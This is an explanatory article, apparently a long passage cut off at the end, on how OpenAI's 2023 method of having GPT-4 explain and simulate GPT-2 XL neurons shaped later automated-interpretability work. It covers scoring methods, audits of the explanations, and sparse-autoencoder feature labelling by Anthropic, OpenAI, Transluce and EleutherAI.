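# How the 2023 paper "Language models can explain neurons in language models" shaped automated interpretability

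## How the 2023 method explains a neuron and scores the explanation

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to describe what the inner parts of other AI models do. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), ten researchers at OpenAI (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 then simulated each neuron by predicting its activity from the explanation alone, and the researchers measured how accurate the predictions were. Later researchers kept this loop of explaining and simulating, applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a model's activity into simpler parts) instead of neurons, and looked for scoring methods that needed less computation.

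GPT-2 XL is the *subject model*, the model whose internals the researchers want to understand. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. Each neuron outputs one number, its *activation*, at every token. If a neuron's activation is high on "Tuesday" and "Friday" and near zero elsewhere, the neuron plausibly responds to days of the week.

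Researchers used to guess what a neuron responds to by reading texts on which it fired. OpenAI argued in its announcement that this manual work could not keep up with networks of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Many neurons are also *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them, whether a person or a model writes it.

### Writing the explanation

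GPT-4 explains a neuron from examples of text that makes it fire. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts containing its highest activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list with one token per line, each beside its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4 had to summarise in one sentence what the neuron responds to.

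Sources differ on how many texts are searched and how many are shown. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, report 50,000 searched and 20 shown. The figures from Lee and colleagues are probably more reliable because they ran OpenAI's released code, and prompt length also supports their figure of five excerpts shown. They found that the list format takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. Twenty excerpts would therefore take about 5,100 tokens, more than the roughly 4,100 that most of the models they used could take in at once. Five excerpts need about 1,300, which fits within the average prompt they measured, 2,338 tokens including the worked examples.

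The long list was unnecessary. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer the plain excerpt followed by only the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly, which cut the prompt to 959 tokens. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer and stayed the same with GPT-4. The exact activation values apparently help the explainer little, at least when it sees only the strongest examples.

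### Scoring by simulation

A fluent explanation may still be wrong, so GPT-4 tests it in a second role, the *simulator*. The simulator receives the explanation and some excerpts that the explainer was not given, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The prediction is the average of the possible activation values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each. If GPT-4 assigns a 10% probability to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the simulated activation is 1.1. Calculating this average requires the simulator's token probabilities. Lee and colleagues could not get these for GPT-4, so they had to simulate with a version of GPT-3.5.

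The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the true activations $a_i$, taken over all the tokens $i$ in the scoring excerpts:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the averages of the simulated and true activations. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and a score of 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the simulator can use a scale of 0 to 10 even though the neuron does not. At a score of 0.8, the simulated activations account for only 64% (0.8 squared) of the variance in the neuron's activations.

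The score depends heavily on which excerpts are used to calculate it. Random text works poorly, as Atkinson and Feucht explain, because most neurons fire rarely. A few hundred random tokens may contain no activation at all, which puts a zero in the formula's denominator. Polysemantic neurons add to the problem, since an explanation of their strongest behaviour will miss the rest. The team therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, which mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with five of each. The strongly activating excerpts test whether the explanation covers what the neuron responds to most. The random ones lower the score of an explanation so loose that the simulator predicts activity everywhere.

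What such a mix rarely contains is a near miss. Suppose that a neuron fires on "stop", but only after "don't". (Leo Gao, one of the ten authors, found a "don't stop" neuron during the project.) GPT-4 explains it as "the word stop", and the simulator then works through a short text:

| Token | Bus | stop | . | Don't | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

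The true activations average 2 and the simulated ones 4. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is $\sqrt{120}\times\sqrt{80}\approx 98$, so the score is about 0.61. Only the mismatch on "Bus stop" lowers the score. Without it, the two rows would be identical and the same wrong explanation would score a perfect 1.

Real scoring sets look much more like the text without the bus stop. In a set of ten 64-token excerpts, with one "don't stop" in each of the five strongly activating ones, a bus stop in one of the random excerpts would add a single false alarm among 640 tokens and lower the score only to about 0.91. EleutherAI, a research group that later built open tools for the same job, described the method as biased toward recall because a broad explanation covers everything the neuron fires on and loses little for covering other text too. The OpenAI team knew of this tendency, and their contributions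 statement credits Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

### Scoring by ablation

Correlation also leaves open whether an explanation captures anything that matters to the subject model's behaviour. The team had a more direct test for that, *ablation scoring*, which Atkinson and Feucht call the paper's gold standard. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on a text, overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and check how far the model's predictions of the next token move. As a yardstick they overwrite the neuron with its average activation instead, which wipes out whatever information it carried. The score is

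$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

where $m(x)$ stands for the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $n=s(x)$ for the run with simulated activations and $n=\mu$ for the run with the average. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the positions in the text. If the simulated activations leave the predictions untouched, the score is 1. If they do no better than the constant average, it is 0.

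Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because it requires extra runs of the subject model for every neuron, while correlation scoring needs only the two lists of numbers. The team found that correlation scores tracked ablation scores reasonably well and mostly used correlation. They also compared correlation scores with human judgments, since an explanation could in principle help GPT-4 predict activations through some cue that means nothing to a human reader. People tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores. Neither check helps much with the "stop" problem, though. Ablation on texts without a bus stop will not reveal the error, and a person who judges an explanation against the neuron's strongest examples would miss it for the same reason.

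According to the paper's contributions statement, Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised and implemented the first simulation and scoring method. Steven Bills built the explanation and scoring pipeline with Saunders and made the open-source version. Bills also ran the experiments with human contractors and the experiments that varied the size of the three models. Jeff Wu built the ablation machinery, and Dan Mossing ran the final ablation experiments. Wu and Saunders led the project.

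### What the scores showed

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, and researchers were still reanalysing the dataset in 2026. Over 1,000 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to explain many interesting neurons well.

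Average scores are low. Atkinson and Feucht report a mean of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, and scores generally fall in later layers. Most of the thousand or so good explanations also came from the early layers. Lee and colleagues reran the original prompt on 480 neurons spread evenly across the layers, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate the neurons, and got an average of 0.12.

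The team found several ways to raise the scores a little. One was to have GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revise the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Using a more capable explainer also helped, though scores rose slowly as capability increased. Training the subject model with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) raised scores too. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and, by human evaluation, were also better simulators.

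Scores dropped sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. This trend mattered most for the purpose of the work because OpenAI eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to find safety problems before and after deployment, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was small by 2023 standards.

### An audit of the best explanations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested whether the highest-scoring explanations were reliable despite the low average score. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 in the released data, about 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 of them at random.

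They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. To test whether the neuron fires on all fitting text, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron fired. To test whether it fires on other text, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

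Precision, the share of examples fitting the explanation on which the neuron fired, was 0.64. Recall, the share of the neuron's firings that fit the explanation, was 0.50. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, labelled "days of the week", did not fire on a Thursday but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The explanations were still informative, since pairing them with random neurons gave a combined precision-and-recall score (F1) of 0.00, against 0.56 for the real pairs. Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a better result. The correlation was −0.1, though all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation harder to detect.

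The recall figure is a little harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that explanations scoring 0.8 or more account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Weak activations on stray words fall outside that claim. The same threshold makes the precision figure generous, since even the faintest response counted as a hit. Yet the neurons did not fire on a third of the examples that should have activated them, which is hard to dismiss.

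This also follows from the "stop" example. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a neuron fires only on "2000" but the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%. Their own test samples from the explanation itself, so half of the examples would contain "2001" and precision would drop to 0.50.

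Huang and colleagues also tested for causal effects in separate experiments. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with the one from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They made these swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, concepts that together cover 27% of all the explanations. They swapped groups of neurons, ranked by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. It beat random selection on numbers, but did far worse than a simple baseline that picked neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task.

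OpenAI had conceded some of this when it announced the method. It said the method describes what a neuron responds to but not what the neuron does as a result. A neuron that fires on periods might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The company also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The other limits it listed were the method's heavy use of computing power and the possibility that a neuron's behaviour is too complex for a short sentence or follows a concept people have no word for. The audit then showed how large the problem was among the explanations that looked safest to use. On most of the tasks tested, using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random.

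Huang and colleagues also thought that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English for explanations. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They further concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong thing to explain, because a model spreads its concepts over many of them. The OpenAI team had already begun to address this with an experiment by Gao that searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain more easily.

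## From explaining neurons to explaining features

In the OpenAI experiment, Gao searched among *directions*, which are weighted sums of the activations in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. Bills and colleagues credit Gao with the idea and all the experiments.

As Atkinson and Feucht describe, the search starts with a random direction and then repeats two steps. First, GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations, as it would for a neuron. Then an optimiser adjusts the direction's weights so that its true activations correlate better with the simulated ones. The simulated activations stay fixed during this second step, so the correlation depends only on the weights, and the optimiser can use calculus to work out how changing each weight would raise the correlation.

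In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons scored below 0.718. The comparison favours the directions, though, because the search optimised the same score that OpenAI then reported. The procedure also doesn't ensure that GPT-2 XL uses the directions, or that a set of them accounts for the whole layer.

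### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders also look for directions, but without using an explainer. The motivation is a theory of why neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, so one neuron takes part in several. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once, and text is rarely, for example, both Korean and an HTTP request.

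If that is right, the concepts should be recoverable as directions, with more directions than neurons and only a few active at any token. A sparse autoencoder searches for such a set. Its encoder turns the layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

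Training sets the weight matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every direction at 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

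Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for Korean text, (0, 1) for citations and (0.6, 0.8) for HTTP requests. The first neuron fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests, so it is polysemantic. If an HTTP request produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild them as 3 units of Korean text plus 4 units of citations, or as 5 units of HTTP request. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

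No explanation or simulation score enters this training, which makes the explain-and-simulate loop a fairer test of features than it was of Gao's directions.

### Features against other directions

In September 2023, four months after OpenAI's paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues ran that test on Pythia-70M, a small open model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Most of their autoencoders worked on the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They used top-and-random scoring, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

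"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compared 150 features per layer with the same number of directions from each of four other sources. Two of these were random directions and the individual coordinates of the residual stream. The other two were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. The features scored far higher in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no lead in the final layer.

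The scores were uneven even in an early layer. The first five features of layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words beginning with it. GPT-4 explained the feature that scored −0.11 as "actions performed by a subject or object".

Scoring higher than the coordinates of the residual stream is little evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, because those coordinates are not neurons and turned out to be no easier to interpret than random directions. When Cunningham and colleagues compared features with neurons separately, many features scored higher than the neurons, but many others never activated. With twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score.

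They also checked whether the mix of strong and random excerpts had produced the advantage. On random excerpts alone, every method scored much lower, but the features kept their lead, especially in early layers. The decline in later layers may mean that the autoencoders work less well there. Or GPT-4 may have explained late features poorly, because these are often best described by their effect on the output and it saw only the text that activated them.

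### Anthropic's test with harder examples

In its October 2023 paper, Anthropic put more work into choosing examples. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and focused on one autoencoder with 4,096 features. They left out 460 features that were almost never active. They worried that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one reads only their strongest examples, so they divided each feature's activations into ranges from weak to strong and sampled from every range.

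Claude 2 wrote the explanations and, in a separate conversation, predicted the activations. The excerpts came from four sources:

| Source of the excerpts | For explaining | For scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest range of activations | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other ranges, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Top-activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The last source supplies the near misses that OpenAI's scoring sets rarely contained. For a "don't stop" feature, it would include excerpts with "stop" after other words, so the explanation "the word stop" could fail on as many as a third of the scoring excerpts. To write the explanation, Claude also received eight worked examples and the output tokens that the feature made most and least likely. In the scoring test, the explanation was its only information about the feature, though it again received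 eight worked examples of the task. Claude wrote a predicted activation from 0 to 9 after each of the 540 tokens (nine tokens per excerpt), so the researchers did not need its token probabilities.

The score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true activations, which compares their rank order instead of their sizes. If Claude predicted the same value everywhere, the score was zero. Features scored significantly higher than neurons, and the results were almost the same with the Pearson correlation. However, features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than features from the original model.

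Features also scored higher than neurons in human ratings. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated both without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for ranges of feature activations and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

The sampling still made the task easier than it would be on real text. Most features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, but half or more of the scoring excerpts came from places where the feature fired or seemed likely to. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each excerpt by how common that kind of excerpt is. Many features then scored close to zero, and the neurons' scores fell less.

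They did not think these weighted scores were a good guide either. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and its explanation causes a false alarm on one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms for every real activation. A person could still learn from the explanation what the feature is about, but it would be close to useless for picking out the feature's activations in ordinary text. The unweighted scores do not show this.

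#### Predicting the output

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether an explanation helps predict a feature's effect on the output, which OpenAI's explanations did not cover. They gave Claude the explanation of a feature together with 100 possible next tokens, 50 of them random and 50 that the feature makes more likely, and asked which would plausibly follow when the feature was active. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

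The explainer based its explanations on both the feature's activations and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The researchers kept those ten out of the test, but similar tokens would still be easier to recognise. The test also suits a one-layer model, in which the features act almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, a feature can affect the output through later layers in ways that a list of promoted tokens does not capture.

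#### What full simulation would cost

A more complete test would replace every feature activation in a layer with its simulated value and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This is OpenAI's ablation scoring applied to a whole layer at once. Bricken and colleagues did not attempt it. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token context would take about 410 million predictions and cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time, and a proper test would need many contexts.

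### Claude 3 Sonnet and the specificity rubric

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied autoencoders to a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), they trained three on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To compare features with neurons, they reused the 2023 pipeline, with the newer Claude 3 Opus writing the explanations and predicting the activations. On average, 100 randomly chosen features scored significantly higher than 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features were also mostly not copies of individual neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

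Templeton and colleagues added a rubric, which Claude 3 Opus used to rate how well a feature's description matched text on which the feature had fired. It rated roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest activations all matched the descriptions closely, but weaker ones matched less well. For example, the bridge feature also fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four features for their straightforward meanings, so they are poor evidence about features in general. A random sample is more informative, and in that sample features scored significantly higher than neurons for specificity on the rubric.

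*Specificity* here means that the concept is present whenever the feature fires. The rubric cannot measure *sensitivity*, or whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, because it rates only texts on which the feature has fired. The "don't stop" neuron would pass with the explanation "the word stop", since every text that activates it contains the word. Broad explanations therefore have an advantage on the rubric too. In the earlier audit by Huang and colleagues, "recall" corresponds to specificity and "precision" to sensitivity.

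Templeton and colleagues acknowledged the gap. Testing sensitivity requires text about a concept that was chosen without the feature in mind, and they found it difficult to generate such text without bias. A feature may also represent something narrower than its description, so its failure to activate on matching text could reflect a bad description rather than a bad feature. But a test of explanations should catch bad descriptions. As their one basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

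Anthropic also tested features' causal effects. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. This is weak evidence about typical features, since Anthropic picked this one by hand and pushed it far beyond its normal range.

### OpenAI returns to the "stop" problem

Six of the ten people who wrote the 2023 paper were also among the nine who wrote *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's main work on autoencoders. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, which had been the explainer model in the 2023 paper. They dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the $k$ largest feature activations at each token, setting the rest to zero.

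They criticised the 2023 score for its bias toward recall, citing the "stop" explanation. They expected such failures to worsen as autoencoders grow, because larger ones have rarer and more specific features. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, because a rare feature's false alarms may be scattered over a huge amount of text, and GPT-4 would have to simulate the feature on all of it.

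For this test, they therefore replaced English explanations with an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a program that explains a feature as a set of short token patterns. The program starts with a text that activates the feature and cuts words from the beginning, leaving the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't", the program would keep both words.

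Matching a pattern takes almost no compute, so Gao and colleagues could measure precision as well as recall. The results varied widely. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. In GPT-2 small, features were generally easiest to explain when the autoencoder had many of them and few were active at once. Compared with the usual sparsity penalty, keeping only the top $k$ activations raised recall by more than half and lowered precision by less than a tenth.

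Simulating features this way takes little compute, so Gao and colleagues could also run a version of the test that had been too compute-intensive for Anthropic. They used the token patterns to simulate every feature of a GPT-2 small autoencoder, decoded the simulated activations and put the result back into the model. The model predicted text better than it would have if the explanations had captured only pairs of adjacent words. This is a weak standard, and token patterns can hardly describe a feature for deception or for errors in code. Gao and colleagues hoped to find richer explanations that would still take little compute to simulate.

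### Reasons to stay with neurons

Unlike neurons, features come from an autoencoder that reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. A complete explanation of every feature would still leave out the information the autoencoder lost.

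Transluce, a research organisation, chose to explain neurons for a more practical reason. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued that good descriptions of neurons were already useful for understanding a model and avoided the computation needed to train an autoencoder. They also saw a possible use for polysemantic neurons. Some neurons for biblical topics fired on texts unrelated to the Bible, and if superposition causes such misfires, observing the neurons could help trace the model's mistakes. They left open which units suit which task, and their method also works on features.

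"Scaling Automatic Neuron Description" (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. It kept most of the 2023 method but replaced GPT-4, which had served as both explainer and simulator, with small models trained for each role. The explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, wrote 25 candidate descriptions for a neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. The simulator, a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations went into the database.

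The original GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and the best-scoring ones were used as examples to train the explainer. The simulator learned to output an activation for each token directly, which made the prompt much shorter.

The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Only $5,174 of this went to simulation. If most excerpts ran to their full 95 tokens, the simulation made about 54 billion predictions at around 10 cents per million, a few hundred times less than the price in Anthropic's estimate a year before.

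In a test on 100 neurons, the new descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, whereas in OpenAI's test human descriptions had outscored GPT-4's. But the explainer generated 25 descriptions per neuron and the expert wrote about three, and only the best of each counted. When Choi and colleagues rescored both sets with a larger Llama model that had no special training for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 for the explainer and 0.34 for the expert. Much of the apparent progress since 2023 therefore came from a better simulator. Choi and colleagues warned that a fine-tuned simulator might also learn links between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to a human reader.

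Two of the same researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, later co-wrote *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), which strengthened the case for neurons. It found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace how a model produces its outputs. Sparsity was a large part of the argument for features, but it does not make each neuron easy to describe, since a rarely active neuron can still have several unrelated meanings.

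One response is to write several explanations for each neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) first have a language model draft a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue in the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. The system then splits the draft into single conditions, groups them by meaning, and rewrites each group's explanation over about five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. In the layers they tested, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama.

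These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's because Liu and colleagues score each explanation on the texts that belong to its own meaning, whereas each 2023 explanation had to account for everything the neuron did. The number of meanings depends on how many cues the first draft contains and how finely the system groups them. The repeated rewriting also requires more computation, which Liu and colleagues say may limit the method on very large models or when someone wants to explain every neuron.

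## Open tools that label millions of features

Scoring takes more compute than explaining in explain-and-simulate, because the simulator has to predict an activation for every token of every scoring excerpt. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens needed to score one feature on 100 short excerpts. A simulator that writes out its predictions token by token processes about 497,000 input tokens and generates about 47,000.

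Bills and colleagues had a faster version, in which the simulator processes a whole excerpt with a blank beside each token. The researchers calculate all the activations at once from the probabilities the simulator assigns to the possible values at each blank. This takes about 105,000 input tokens and almost no output. But it requires the probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models do not give to users, so anyone who could not run a large open model had to use the slow version.

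### EleutherAI's pipeline

In July 2024, EleutherAI released an open pipeline that replaces simulation with easier tests. Paulo and colleagues presented a later version at ICML in 2025, along with a code library called delphi. They applied the pipeline to autoencoders for two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B (up to 131,000 features per layer) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (262,000).

The pipeline first runs the subject model on 10 million tokens from a public training corpus and records when each feature fires. In the larger Gemma autoencoders, 15% of features never fired on this text and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% never fired, so which features get an explanation depends partly on the choice of text.

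The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 excerpts that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long. The prompt shows each excerpt as plain text with the activating tokens marked, much as Lee and colleagues had recommended, and lists those tokens' activations underneath. In one of the worked examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Using 40 excerpts instead of 10 raised scores slightly, but using 60 brought no further gain. This setup mostly can't capture features that depend on a longer stretch of text, which Paulo and colleagues left for future work.

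### Detection and fuzzing

The last step is scoring. EleutherAI argues for easier tests on the grounds that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier, separating text that activates the feature from text that does not. A feature is inactive almost everywhere, so predicting when it activates seems more important than predicting how strongly. Paulo and colleagues argue that a very simple predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by outputting the feature's average nonzero activation wherever it predicts the feature will activate, and zero everywhere else.

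Whether that is right depends on how much the nonzero activations vary. Suppose that a feature fires with probability $p$ and that its nonzero activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A yes-or-no predictor that is always right then captures this share of the variance:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

For a rare feature, $p$ is small enough to ignore. The share is then 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 50% if the two are equal. The argument is therefore good for features that fire at a fairly constant strength, but weaker for features whose strength varies widely.

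*Detection* is the more direct of the two main tests. The scorer, usually the same Llama model, receives the explanation and five shuffled passages, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each passage. For every feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 passages where the feature was inactive. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. The scorer outputs one digit per passage instead of one activation per token, which takes less compute and makes it practical to include many weakly activating passages. False alarms count as heavily as misses, so an explanation can't score well just by being broad.

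*Fuzzing* tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens, which detection does not. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. In one worked example, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A passage with "tight end" marked is correct, and a passage about line coaches with "about" and "men" marked is not. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, the wrong marks fell on random tokens inside activating passages, so the scorer could not judge the marks by recognising the topic alone.

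Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One Gemma feature was explained as verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb, but 0.43 on detection, because these verbs appear in nearly every passage. Fuzzing can also be too easy. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to identify which parts of the address activated the feature, while the fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text.

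Neither test does much to solve the "stop" problem, because passages drawn at random rarely contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking the non-activating passages from features with similar directions, which would supply more near misses.

### Embedding, surprisal and intervention scoring

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating passage lies closer to the explanation than a random non-activating one does. This quickly catches explanations on the wrong topic, but it works less well for words with a grammatical role. A feature for "plus" and similar connectives scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence containing "plus" can be about anything.

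In surprisal scoring, a language model calculates how probable each passage is when it follows the explanation and when it follows the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of passages that activate the feature more than that of other passages. The test can identify an explanation that sounds relevant but doesn't help predict the text. Paulo and colleagues thought their version needed more work because its scores agreed least with the others.

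Intervention scoring is for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One Gemma feature makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. In this test, the explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers activate a feature artificially. The subject model then continues a set of prompts with and without the intervention, and the scorer measures how much more probable the explanation is after the altered text:

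$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]$$

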